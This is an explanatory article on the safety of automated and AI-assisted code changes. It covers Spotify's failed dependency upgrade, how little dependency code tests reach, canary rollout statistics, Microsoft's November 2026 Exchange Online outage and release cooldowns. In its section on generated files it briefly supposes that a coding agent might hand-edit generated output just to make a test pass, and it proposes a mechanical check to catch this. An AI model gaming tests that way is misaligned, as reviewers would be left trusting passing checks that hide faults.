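*AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (Singer, 2026), published that September by the company's head of technology and platforms, reports in one sentence that an automated dependency upgrade earlier in the year passed Spotify's checks, failed in production and affected users. Singer does not name the dependency, explain the cause, or say how many services took the upgrade, how long users had trouble or how engineers repaired it. Spotify published a separate report on a failure in podcast publishing that June, but by 9 November its engineering blog had none on the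 dependency upgrade.

Singer doesn't say whether an agent wrote the change. A script seems more likely, because Spotify has used scripts for routine version updates for years and introduced Honk for changes that scripts handled badly. But the same passage describes both kinds of automation. If the dependency was one of Spotify's own libraries, an agent may have helped write the new release, even if a script distributed it. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, published in June 2026, says developers working with an AI agent write the vast majority of the company's pull requests.

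Spotify is responding by strengthening its safeguards, expanding its capacity to roll changes back, and scheduling automated changes for the working hours of the teams that own the code. The last measure is puzzling because Spotify said in 2023 that it already merged automated changes only during those hours, and never on weekends or holidays. The rule may have lapsed or may not have covered this kind of change, or the upgrade may have merged during the day and reached production later. Scheduling changes for working hours means that somebody who knows the service is at work when it fails, though it doesn't make a bad change less likely.

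Singer attributes the problems that have tested Spotify's quality to the pace of change, not to "AI slop", or poor code written by AI. The title of InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) indicates that pace. The two explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, because more changes bring more failures even when each is as safe as before, and Singer gives no failure rate per change. Nor can the rate be calculated from the 2.5 million automated pull requests that Spotify had merged by June 2026, because Singer offers this upgrade as an example, not as a complete count of failures.

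This is also Spotify's own account, and Spotify sells Fleetshift and Honk to other companies. Gergely, an outside critic who writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, stopped publishing video podcasts on Spotify in July 2026 after three outages in five weeks. Gergely suspects that Spotify has put AI ahead of reliability. The evidence is mostly that the outages happened while Spotify was enthusiastic about AI, and none of the three is known to involve the dependency upgrade. But Gergely did find that Spotify's report on the June podcast failure said customers first reported the problem later than they actually had. Spotify corrected the timeline after Gergely complained.

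### What a passing test leaves open

A passing test shows that a program did what the test checked, under the test's conditions. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (Monce, Degueule and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from commons-text, a Java library. One of its functions splits text into parts and returns them as a list. In version 1.9, a program calling the function could add items to the list or remove them. For version 1.10, a maintainer simplified the code, and the function began to return a fixed-size list. The function's name and declared return type stayed the same, so programs that used it still compiled.

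Suppose a shop's test gives this function the text "apple,banana" and checks that the result contains those two items. The test passes with both versions. Code elsewhere in the shop that adds "cherry" to the result works with version 1.9 but crashes with 1.10. The test ran the changed function but checked only which items the result contained.

#### Behaviour that nobody promised

The maintainer who simplified that function could hardly have known who was adding items to the list. Hyrum's law holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. Spotify reports seeing this in its own code.

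The more services use a library, the more likely a change to it is to break at least one of them. Suppose one service in 1,000 relies on some undocumented behaviour of the library. If n services use the library, the chance that at least one relies on that behaviour is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With ten services, the chance is about 1%, so a maintainer can almost certainly change the behaviour without breaking any of them. With 3,000 services, roughly the number Spotify runs in production, it is 95%.

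The same law explains why even a careful maintainer can't prevent breakage just by leaving documented behavior unchanged. Somebody can depend on undocumented details such as response times, the order of results or the wording of error messages. The three-second timeout in the earlier example is a change to such a detail if the documentation never mentioned the default.

#### Stand-ins for real services

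Tests often replace a database, another company's service or a whole library with a stub or mock, which is a stand-in that returns prepared answers. This makes tests fast and lets them run without a network. But if a service's tests replace the HTTP client with a stub that always returns "payment approved", they never run the new client, so they would still pass if its timeout were three milliseconds instead of three seconds.

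In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) had language models write tests to detect breaking updates and forbade them to use mocks for this reason. Stubs are still sensible for testing a team's own logic, but they become a problem when the team merges updates automatically on the assumption that a passing test is evidence about the dependency.

#### Differences between the build and production

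Many Spotify programs that process data run on Google's cloud, where dozens of components interact in ways that are hard to reproduce in tests. These programs typically run once an hour or once a day, so a fault may not show until long after the merge. Some faults corrupt the data without causing an error. Spotify said in 2023 that the vast majority of its components had no manual testing or staging environment, which is a copy of production for trying out changes. Automated tests were therefore nearly the only way to catch a fault before deployment.

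The machines that run the checks can also differ from the ones the software needs. In late 2025, Honk's checks ran only on Linux machines with x86 processors, but some of Spotify's backend systems used ARM64 processors and its iPhone app needed macOS. By June 2026, Honk could run builds on several operating systems.

A conflict between library versions may also appear only when a program runs. Raj and colleagues describe a project that upgraded the Java library jackson-databind from version 2.10.5.1 to 2.14.1. The new version needed a class that was missing from the installed version of a companion library, jackson-core. The project's code and the functions it called had not changed, but the program crashed when it tried to create one of the library's main objects. Sixteen of the project's tests happened to create that object, and all of them failed, but a project without such a test would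 have discovered the problem only in production.

Test environments rarely have production's traffic either, so they can miss small problems that add up under load. In Spotify's podcast failure of 24 June, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing each episode needed, a scheduling bug had cut throughput by about 10%, and a batch job was competing with new episodes for the same machines. Episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A test that processed a single episode would probably have passed despite all three problems.

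### How much dependency code tests reach

The most detailed measurements are several years old. *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?* (Hejderup and Gousios, 2021) studied 521 Java projects that displayed badges for testing or code quality. It listed every call from each project to its dependencies and recorded which of these calls the project's tests made.

The researchers then created about 1.1 million artificial updates to the dependencies of 262 projects. Each update contained one small, deliberate mistake, such as a "greater than" where the original had "greater than or equal to". They also built Uppdatera, a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. It finds which functions differ between two versions of a dependency and traces whether the project can reach any of them.

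| | Direct dependencies | Transitive dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that tests reached (median project) | 58% | about 20% |
| Planted faults that tests caught (average) | 47% | 35% |
| Planted faults that Uppdatera caught (average) | 74% | 64% |

Hejderup and Gousios planted faults only in functions that the tests already ran, so the 47% doesn't account for untested code. The tests ran the faulty function and still passed more often than not, like the test with the apple and the banana.

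Multiplying the share of calls that tests reach by the share of faults they catch there estimates the overall detection rate. The average project's tests reached 55% of direct calls. If tests never catch a fault in code they don't reach, they would catch about 0.55 × 0.47, or 26%, of small faults spread evenly over all direct calls. The same calculation gives about 9% for transitive dependencies. These figures are rough because the averages come from different sets of projects and the lists of calls include some that can never happen. Projects also varied widely, and a quarter of them caught at least 80% of the faults in direct dependencies.

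This doesn't mean that three in four bad releases get through. A library's own tests would stop many planted faults before release, so real faults are rarer than planted ones. The faults that get past those tests are probably also harder for a user's tests to catch.

#### Newer measurements

Later experiments suggest that tests are much better at catching large faults. Monce and colleagues emptied library functions so that they returned nothing, zero or a similar default. The tests of 27 projects that used the two libraries caught 89% of the 158 faults. As in the earlier study, the tests already ran the affected functions.

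Real updates rarely make tests fail. Monce and colleagues cite a study in which moving dependencies to their latest versions caused test failures in only 2.3% of 8,086 Java packages. We can't tell from this figure alone whether most updates are harmless or most tests are weak.

AI-written tests might fill the gaps. BreakGuard finds each place where a project uses a library, has a model write tests for it, and runs them against the old and new versions. In the best configuration, it caught 27 of 89 real breaking updates (30.3%), at a cost of about $0.90 each. Most of those 27 caused crashes, and it missed most changes that gave a different result without crashing. The projects' own tests had already caught all 89 failures, so this experiment can't show how many faults AI tests would catch that a good test suite misses. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, and current ones would probably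 do better.

### Breaking changes in compatible releases

A team that automatically accepts only releases whose version numbers promise compatibility can still take in breaking changes. Under semantic versioning, every release except a major one carries that promise. In *Breaking Bad?*, Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues (2021) studied 119,879 upgrades of Java libraries and found breaking changes in 20.1% of non-major releases. The share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

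Most of these changes did no harm, because they affected parts of a library that no other program in the sample used. Only 7.9% of the programs that depended on the libraries were affected. This older work covers only binary compatibility, meaning whether an already compiled program can still connect to the new version, so removing a function counts as a break but shortening a timeout or returning a fixed-size list does not.

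This method may well leave out most breaking changes. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites a study in which changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that npm maintainers had marked as such. Users had a warning about those, but maintainers can't mark a break they don't know about, and neither can a coding agent that writes the release notes.

*Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 97 studies and found that minor and patch releases still routinely break programs, and that transitive dependencies are the largest single source of breaks that affect users. The 43 detection methods it examined were accurate for changes such as a removed function, but covered changes in behaviour poorly. Version numbers still help in deciding which updates to examine closely, but a small increase is weak evidence that an update is safe to merge without reading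 it.

### Why the fleet's tests are worth more together

Weak tests in individual repositories can still give a strong warning when their results are combined. Suppose an upgrade breaks 40 of 3,000 services, and each broken service's tests have a 47% chance of catching the problem. On average, the tests will stop the upgrade in 19 repositories. If the system decides on each repository separately, it will merge the upgrade in the other 21 and break those services. Stopping the upgrade everywhere after a cluster of failures would protect them.

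If the tests were independent, the chance that none of the 40 would detect the problem would be 0.53⁴⁰, or less than one in ten billion. But test suites can share blind spots, as coding agents do. Services built from the same template may use the same stub for the same library, in which case an upgrade to that library can break all 40 services without failing a single test. Spotify deliberately keeps its backend services similar, and has found that agents work better in consistent code. That consistency may also make test suites more likely to have the same gaps, but it makes the gaps easier to fix, because a better test in the template can help every service built from it.

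### Why people miss mistakes in lockfiles and generated files

Buffer, which makes a tool for scheduling social-media posts, keeps many programs in one repository with one shared lockfile. According to Buffer, a merged dependency change meant for a single backend service unexpectedly rewrote the lockfile and altered the versions that other programs used. The backend stayed healthy, but the web app stuck on its loading screen for about 25 minutes. Engineers restored the old lockfile and redeployed, but restoring that file alone didn't trigger a new build, so they had to deploy a second time. Buffer does not say whether a person, a bot or an agent made the change.

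A reviewer had little chance of predicting this from the lockfile. For each package, a lockfile typically records the version, a download address and a checksum, which is a long string computed from the package's contents. A small request can change thousands of these lines. Nobody can tell by reading them whether a checksum is right or whether 300 package versions will work together, so the line that breaks the web app doesn't stand out.

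Generated code causes similar trouble, although a person can read it. A reviewer who sees 6,000 rewritten lines needs to know whether the generator produces those lines from the current specification. An agent might have edited one of them directly to make a test pass, and the next run of the generator would remove the edit. The reviewer can't spot such an edit by reading the file, but a computer can easily check for it.

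### Which mechanical checks help

#### Regenerating the files and comparing them

The build server can run the approved version of the generator on the specification and compare the result with the files in the pull request. If they differ at all, the check fails. This catches hand edits, output from the wrong version of the generator, and a specification that somebody changed without regenerating the code. The generator has to produce the same output from the same specification every time, so its output can't include things like the current date.

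With this check in place, reviewers can focus on the specification, the template and the generator's version, which are usually much shorter than the output. But the check shows only that the files came from the generator. If the template contains a three-second timeout, the server will reproduce it, and the comparison will pass in all 400 repositories.

#### Resolving the versions again

A similar check works for lockfiles. The server works out the versions again from the manifest alone and compares them with the lockfile. It should ignore releases newer than the lockfile, which would cause harmless differences, and npm has an option for this. Any remaining difference may mean that an agent wrote an entry by hand or that the lockfile contains a version the manifest doesn't allow.

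It also helps to build and test the project with the newest dependency versions its manifest accepts. People who install a published package get versions chosen this way, so a package can pass all its tests with the locked versions and still fail for everyone who installs it.

Neither check would necessarily have prevented Buffer's failure, because its rewritten lockfile may have been exactly what the package manager produced. A short summary of the change might have helped more, such as "requested: one package for one service; changed: 212 packages in nine programs". The server could then build and test all nine programs. Buffer's error appeared in the browser, so one of those tests would have had to load the page to catch it.

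#### Building the programs that depend on the change

The maintainers of a shared component can also build its users' programs before releasing a change. Spotify's tool for this, Fleetsweep, applies a proposed change to a temporary branch in each chosen repository, runs the builds and tests there, and sends the combined results to whoever wrote the change. Nobody else receives a pull request. In 2023, engineers commonly used it when they thought a library upgrade might be incompatible. Singer doesn't say whether anyone ran it on the upgrade that failed in 2026.

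Running the dependants' tests catches failures in uses of a component that its maintainers never thought of. It can also show that a change would break programs across the fleet, which can go unnoticed when each program merges the change separately. But it takes a lot of computing, and the maintainers of a public package can't build private programs they don't know about. Stubs and gaps in the dependants' tests also limit what the results can show.

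#### Comparing behaviour and tracing changed code

Monce and colleagues' tool, GILESI, uses a project's existing tests to look for problems that the tests themselves miss. It records every exchange between the program and a library while the tests run, including the values the library returns. It then repeats this with the library's new version and reports any difference, even if all the tests pass. In the commons-text example, it would report that the function now returns a different kind of list. It caught 96% of the faults in the emptied functions, compared with 89% for the tests alone.

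A program that only reads the list would get the same report, even though the change can't hurt it. GILESI also can't record an exchange that the tests never make. Uppdatera avoids that limit by tracing the code without running it, but it can raise even more false alarms. Hejderup and Gousios tried it on 22 real pull requests from Dependabot and judged four of them unsafe. The projects' tests missed three of those four. Uppdatera flagged all four, but it also flagged seven of the 15 safe updates. They also looked into 76 cases where it had missed many planted faults, and code generation was the most common reason, with 29 cases.

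An organisation could use either tool to choose which updates a person should read, and merge the rest automatically. Both tools work only with the code and tests they are given, so they can't show how an update behaves under real traffic. Engineers have to run the update in production to find that out, preferably on a canary first.

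## How much can a staged rollout limit the damage?

A staged rollout releases a change to a small part of the fleet, checks for harm, then moves on to larger groups. New software and new configuration trigger most of Google's incidents, according to the company's *Canarying Releases*, so a good check during the rollout could prevent many of them. Staging works best on faults that do obvious harm to ordinary machines within hours, and poorly on those that appear only under unusual conditions. A fault of the second kind caused the most disruptive outage in the history of Microsoft's email service.

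### From the canary to the whole fleet

Suppose a company with 1,000 servers is about to install the HTTP client with the three-second timeout. Twenty of the servers run services that call the slow reporting database, and their calls will fail. If engineers pick ten servers at random as the canary, the chance of including at least one of those 20 is only about 18%. Taking one server from every service would guarantee that the canary includes an affected server, but a company with hundreds of services would need a much larger canary.

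Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also has a rule, described in *implement change*, against changing more than one availability zone in a region at the same time. Each zone is a group of data centres that can run without the other zones, so a bad change should leave most of the region working.

The servers that keep the old version act as a control group. In Google's worked example, a new version fails 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The service's overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. Engineers who separately measure the canary (the servers running the new version) see a 20% error rate there and very few errors in the control group. Comparing the same servers before and after a change is less reliable, because traffic changes too. After a Friday evening release, for instance, engineers would be comparing weekend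 traffic with weekday traffic.

A faulty canary can also harm the control group, for example by overloading a database that both use. Both groups then get worse, so the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends absolute limits as well, such as a maximum error rate for the service. It suggests choosing at most a dozen or so measures that reflect problems users would notice. Error rates and response times usually do, but processor use often doesn't and can cause false alarms. If these happen repeatedly, engineers may ignore the canary or switch it off.

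Bake time, the wait after each stage of a rollout, has to be long enough for the fault to appear. AWS's *New Amazon Builders' Library Article* (2020) announced an article by Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer, on how the company does this. In the passages quoted by Graphite, which makes code-review tools, a typical release waits at least one hour after the first small production stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group. With six later groups, the waits total 25 to 37 hours. Amazon can also require a minimum number of requests, so that an hour with little traffic doesn't count as a success.

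The time of day matters too. Slow performance usually shows only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight may miss it. The period each measure covers also matters. Google gives the example of a 30-minute canary judged by errors per hour, a figure that would include errors from before the canary began.

Teams often use a score to decide whether to stop a rollout. Spinnaker, an open-source deployment tool, scores each canary out of 100 based on how many measures look acceptable compared with the control group. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests 95 as the score needed to pass and 75 as the marginal threshold, below which the canary fails at once. Teams have to adjust both numbers to catch bad releases without stopping too many good ones. Software can apply such rules more consistently than people can. Slack's *the scary thing about automating deploys* describes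 how the company's monitoring program ran alongside its engineers for three months, caught problems faster and more consistently than they did, and then took over deployments.

If the canary fails, the deployment system restores the old version, and engineers look for the cause afterwards. If it passes, the change goes to a wider wave, where the same checks run again with more traffic. IPS News' *At Amazon, it’s a ‘hands-off’ approach to continuous integration and continuous deployment* quotes Liguori as saying that the waves grow to balance risk against speed.

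### What a canary of a given size can detect

Suppose a fault strikes a share q of all machines, and engineers choose n machines at random for the canary. Each machine escapes the fault with probability 1 − q, so all n escape with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability that the canary shows the fault at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Share of machines affected (q) | Canary of 10 | Canary of 100 | Canary of 1,000 | Machines needed for 95% |
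|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 30,000 |

A canary of 100 machines will miss a fault that strikes one machine in 1,000 about nine times out of ten. A 95% chance of detecting it takes about 3,000 machines. In general, the number needed for that chance is about 3/q, where q is the fraction of machines the fault strikes. The same formula works for requests. If Amazon's system waits for 100 requests of one kind, it will very probably detect a fault that affects 3% of them and probably miss one that affects 0.1%.

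Later waves can still limit the damage from a rare fault that the canary misses. By the time a wave has reached 3,000 machines, a fault with q = 0.001 has probably appeared, but it has broken only about three of them. In a fleet of 100,000, stopping there would prevent about 97 more failures. This works only if the checks in the later waves are as careful as those on the canary.

The formula also assumes that engineers will notice the fault as soon as it breaks one machine. Suppose 1% of servers crash on an ordinary day and the fault raises this to 1.1%. In a canary of 3,000 servers, engineers would expect about 30 crashes without the fault, give or take five, and the fault adds only three. Telling the two rates apart, with a 5% risk each of a false alarm and a miss, takes roughly 110,000 servers. Operators usually count requests instead, because a busy service can handle 110,000 in minutes.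 Even so, Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends using a canary only to look for obvious harm, such as a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay.

Faults rarely affect servers at random. If a fault affects only one old server model, and 30 of the fleet's 30,000 servers are of that model, the affected fraction q is 0.001. A random canary of 100 servers has a 9.5% chance of including one of them, but engineers can guarantee one by including a server of each model. Choosing a varied canary can therefore matter more than choosing a large one, and it requires fewer servers.

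Some faults also need a particular event to trigger them, such as the end of the month or a database failure. Let c be the chance that the event happens during the bake time. The chance of detection is then about c[1 − (1 − q)ⁿ], which cannot exceed c. If the event happens on one random day in 100, a one-day canary has at most a 1% chance of showing the fault, even if it covers half the fleet.

A small canary can also hide harm that grows with the size of the rollout. If ten servers out of 1,000 start to send three times as many requests to a shared database, the database's load rises by 2%, and nobody notices. When all 1,000 do it, the load triples. Brooker (2022) makes the related point that even a perfectly safe deployment method leaves the risk that a new component changes how the whole system behaves. Watching the shared database during the later waves would help, since its load would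 already have doubled by the time half the servers had the change.

Few companies publish results from their canary releases. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, reports an estimate by the navigation company Waze that these releases can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. That is a large gain for one precaution, but the figure is Waze's own, and preventing the other three quarters would require other defences.

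### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most of the servers that connect people to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, stopped responding because of a change that had gone through a staged rollout in July. Exchange Online is part of Microsoft 365, for which businesses and other organisations pay for more than 450 million subscriptions. Associated Press' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reported disruption to governments, courts, hospitals, airlines and banks. Within an hour, users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems.

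#### A fault that waited for three months

The July change was a Windows fix made for the gateway servers, which pass users' connections to Exchange Online and other services. Microsoft released it gradually over several weeks and saw no problems, according to its preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

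It contained a latent defect that could cause lock contention, where many tasks wait for the same lock because only one at a time can use a shared part of a program. On the gateway servers, the waiting tasks could use up the processor and memory until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and can run more tasks at once. Microsoft had run its load tests on older machines with fewer cores, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) adds that the test traffic also differed from real traffic.

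Three conditions then coincided:

- About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved Teams traffic from another gateway to the one that Exchange Online uses.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
- Traffic in North America reached its daily peak.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of 20 November, attributes the missing capacity to planned maintenance, whereas the preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before. According to the final report, the combination was within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

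With 14% of the servers missing, each of the others carried about 16% more traffic. When some of them locked up, the traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, as it was designed to do, and those locked up too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. If the traffic had stayed the same, each remaining server would have faced more than five times its usual share. Microsoft had divided the gateway into separate units to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others, but another problem prevented this from working.

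#### Why recovery took almost 24 hours

Engineers received an alert at about 16:20 UTC. They took three hours to work out that the high load came from missing servers, not extra users. Restarting servers helped only briefly, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back.

Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who published a summary, explained that the company's usual ways of undoing a change, which are rollback, staged releases and feature flags (settings that switch a feature on or off), also could not quickly reverse a defect from several months earlier. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that engineers instead wrote a new update that returned the Windows code to its earlier behaviour. They began installing it at 07:20 UTC on 13 November and brought the servers back in batches, starting with Asia and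 the Pacific. Microsoft declared the incident over at 16:10 UTC.

Confusion among the engineers made the delay worse. Managers' memos, described in a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), mentioned more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and diagnostic data scattered over several systems. Lamanna told a review that the component had suffered "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures". Past failures that stayed small may have made the component seem safer than it was.

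#### What a different canary could have caught

A larger canary would not have found the defect under the same conditions, because every gateway server had the change by the end of the July rollout and the fleet ran for three months without showing the fault.

A longer bake time would have been unlikely to help either. Suppose, for illustration, that the gateway loses this much capacity on one day in 20 and receives the Teams traffic on one day in 20, independently. Both would happen on one day in 400, so the chance of seeing them together in 100 days of observation would be about 22%. Few companies would wait that long to finish installing a fix.

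A canary under heavier load might have exposed the fault. Engineers could have chosen servers with many cores and sent them 50% more traffic at the busiest hour, while the other servers still ran the old code. If the canary servers had locked up, the others could have taken over their users. Google lists locking as an example of a fault that appears mainly under heavy load, so this kind of problem was foreseeable, though the exact combination of conditions was not. Artificial traffic on modern hardware might also have exposed the fault. However, Google warns that such traffic may not imitate the shifts that happen in a real system, and a sudden move of Teams traffic is one of those shifts.

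There was also a warning on the day, when isolated servers in some regions failed after the Teams traffic moved, hours before the general failure. Engineers who saw those failures would naturally have suspected the move, because it was the latest change. Moving Teams back to its own gateway might have postponed the outage without revealing the defect.

Limits on how far a failure can spread would have reduced the damage whatever the cause. Microsoft is now working on load shedding, in which an overloaded server refuses some requests so it can answer the rest, and on keeping each region's traffic separate. It also wants to finish urgent repairs faster. In another recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach all servers. For the most urgent security problems, the company aims to finish repairs within one hour of detection, which is too short to include a 12-hour bake time.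 CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both exempted urgent kinds of update from staging, and those updates caused their worst recent outages.

#### What Microsoft said about AI

Microsoft said on 13 November that the outage was not related to a cyberattack or to AI agents. It first blamed an earlier network upgrade, then identified the July fix in its preliminary report two days later, and afterwards repeated that agents were not involved. This rules out agents as a cause but leaves open whether an AI system helped write the fix, as it may do with much of the code at a large software company today. The outage is therefore evidence about the limits of staged rollouts, but very weak evidence about the quality of agents' code. Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose future failures.

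### When many changes overlap

The July change was hard to identify because it was old. A recent change can be just as hard to identify when there are many others. Suppose a company's agents and bots make 2,400 changes a day, spread evenly, and each has a bake time of one hour. Then 2,400 ÷ 24, or 100 changes, are under observation at any moment. If errors jump, any of them could be the cause, and so could something unrelated. With a bake time of 12 hours, 1,200 changes are under observation. Such daily volumes are realistic, since Spotify's automation already made over 1,000 changes a day in 2023.

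Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can confuse each other's results. This is often possible within a single service, since 2,400 changes spread across 3,000 services come to less than one per service a day on average. But services depend on each other, so a bad change to the payment service may first appear as errors in the checkout service and be wrongly attributed to the checkout service's own canary.

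Overlap is worse when many changes go to the same machines. If each of the 100 changes goes to a random 1% of one fleet, about 63% of the machines in any canary also carry at least one of the other changes. The comparison is still fair on average, because those other changes are equally common in the control group, but they add noise and may interact. If every team uses the same convenient servers for its canary, those servers carry all 100 changes while the control group carries none, so engineers can't tell from the results which change caused the harm.

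More changes also mean more false alarms. Suppose one change in 1,000 is bad, and the canary catches 90% of the bad ones but wrongly stops 1% of the good ones. At 2,400 changes a day, that gives about two justified alarms and 24 false ones each day. Engineers will soon stop investigating alarms carefully if twelve out of thirteen are false.

Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to deal with this problem in its cloud service, Azure. Li, Cheng and colleagues described it in a 2020 paper after more than 18 months of use. Gandalf compared the time and place of each fault with all the rollouts in progress, ranked them by how likely each was to be the cause, and judged whether the harm was serious enough to stop one. For one large class of updates, 92.4% of its alarms were justified, and no bad rollout that it watched caused a major outage in Azure's computing service. These results show that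 software can sort out overlapping changes much better than the arithmetic above might suggest, but they come from Microsoft itself and predate coding agents. A system that compares faults with current rollouts would also be unlikely to connect a failure in November with a change from July.

#### Releasing changes in groups

Another answer is to combine changes and test them as one. O'Reilly's *Deployment and Release* describes a "release bus", an hourly release of all the changes that are ready, before which each engineer is asked to confirm that theirs works. According to *Deployment Strategies*, Facebook did something similar in 2017, releasing tens to hundreds of changes together every few hours, first to employees, then to 2% of its servers and then to all of them.

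If the company in the example released each hour's 100 changes as one group, it would have a single canary to watch and a clean control group. But if one change in 1,000 is bad, a group of 100 has a 9.5% chance of containing at least one, so more than two groups a day would fail, each holding up about 99 good changes. To find the bad change, engineers could split the group in half, test one half, and repeat with the half that must contain the fault. That takes up to seven rounds, or seven hours if each round takes an hour. Groups of ten fail only about 1% of the time and need at most four rounds, but the company would have ten to test every hour. Google generally prefers small releases because they are easier to roll back. Groups of changes to unrelated services are also easier to diagnose, since where the errors appear suggests which change to remove first.

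#### Spacing changes by source

Changes from one source, such as a new version of a code generator, may all contain the same fault. Suppose such a version goes to 400 services, and each service's canary has a 10% chance of detecting the fault. If all 400 receive the version in the same hour, about 360 will install it. If engineers release it to 20 services first, the chance that at least one canary detects the fault is about 88%, and stopping the rollout after one confirmed failure would protect the remaining 380.

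Spacing works best when changes from two sources don't start in related services at the same time, so that a cluster of failures points to one source. It also needs a real pause between steps. AWS guidance, which Cloudaware reproduces, lists rapid follow-on deployments without bake time among common mistakes. A company can still make many changes under such a rule, because changes from unrelated sources can proceed in parallel in different parts of the fleet.

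Some companies are already extending their canaries because AI writes more of their code. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which runs kitchens for delivery restaurants, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases and over 95% of those on its most important path. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they credit to careful human inspection, but they wanted a lighter safeguard in case it did.

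### Changes that are hard to undo

A canary limits the damage only if restoring the old version also ends the harm, and it often doesn't when the new version has changed stored data. Suppose an online shop stores prices in euros, and an agent changes the program to store them in cents, so that €12.50 is recorded as 1250. The canary handles 1% of the shop's 100,000 orders an hour and writes them to the database that all the servers share. After an hour, the database contains 1,000 orders priced in cents, and a server running the old version reads 1250 as €1,250.

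The canary has now harmed customers served by the control group, so the damage extends well beyond 1% of the servers. Rolling back stops the program from writing more wrong prices but leaves the 1,000 existing ones. Unless each order records which version wrote it, nobody can be sure whether a price of 1250 means €12.50 or €1,250.

Engineers can avoid this by splitting the change into several releases. The first adds a separate field for cents and writes to both fields, while every server still reads the old one. Once all servers have that release and a script has filled in the new field for old orders, the second release starts to read the new field. Engineers can still roll back safely because the old field is up to date. Only the last release, which deletes the old field, is irreversible, and it can wait for weeks until a tested backup exists. An agent told to "store prices in cents" might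 put all of this into one pull request, so a team would be wise to require the separate steps explicitly.

A rollback also can't reverse a change's effects outside the company's systems, such as a sent email, a payment or an encryption key that a customer has copied elsewhere. Operators can sometimes test such a change on a copy of real traffic and discard the results, which Google calls teeing. The system that handles the copied traffic has to be thoroughly isolated. If it shares a cache with the real service, it distorts the measurements, and if it reaches a card company, it may charge customers twice.

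Even a reversible change can take hours to reverse. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that during an outage in October 2025, Microsoft began to restore the last configuration known to work at 17:40 UTC, and the outage ended at 00:05 UTC. Microsoft restored the configuration in phases to keep the system stable while capacity returned. Rolling back a large fleet also changes the entire fleet, so it carries some of the same risks, including a surge of waiting traffic.

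Feature flags are faster because they leave the new program in place and switch off only the new behaviour. They work as long as the old code is still there and works with the rest of the system. Teams usually delete the old code some time after a successful rollout, because every flag they keep doubles the number of possible combinations of settings, and ten flags allow 1,024. A working switch for the July fix might have shortened Microsoft's outage, although engineers would still have had to get the new setting to servers that had stopped responding.

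## Is it safer to wait before taking an update?

A company can try a new release on ten of its own servers first, but npm and PyPI offer every release to everyone at once. Anyone can install it within seconds of publication, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), a survey of how different tools handle new releases. A project that wants other people to try a release first therefore has to wait. It can do this with a cooldown, a rule that a release must reach a minimum age, often seven days, before the project may install it. Users without a cooldown install the release straight away, and in effect they test it for the users who wait.

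Waiting protects a project if somebody finds a problem with the release in the meantime, but it makes the project less safe if the release fixes a flaw that attackers already know about.

### How quickly people find malicious releases

The security engineer William Woodruff argued in November 2025 for cooldowns, which are waiting periods before taking an update. Attackers who take over a popular package rely on automated tools to install the malicious version in thousands of projects before anyone notices. But somebody usually notices soon and the registry removes that version, so a project that waits will probably never install it. Woodruff examined ten attacks and found that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week to reach projects. A one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the attack on chalk and debug. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) also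 reports that people catch most malicious versions within hours or days, though Semgrep sells security tools.

Ten attacks are a small sample. Even if they were a random draw from all attacks, the true share discovered within a week could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They aren't a random draw, because the list leaves out attacks that nobody has discovered yet. A project with a seven-day cooldown could have installed the xz backdoor four weeks before Andres Freund found it. Attackers can also adapt, for instance by writing code that does nothing for its first ten days. In *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), an early critic accepted Woodruff's claim that cooldowns are easy but doubted that they really solve the problem of malicious dependencies.

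All this evidence concerns attacks, but cooldowns can also protect against honest mistakes. Renovate introduced its version in 2019 partly because npm let authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, after which a project that had already adopted it could no longer build. The developers of Dart's package manager have discussed skipping any version that was quickly replaced, reasoning that the newer one probably fixed something.

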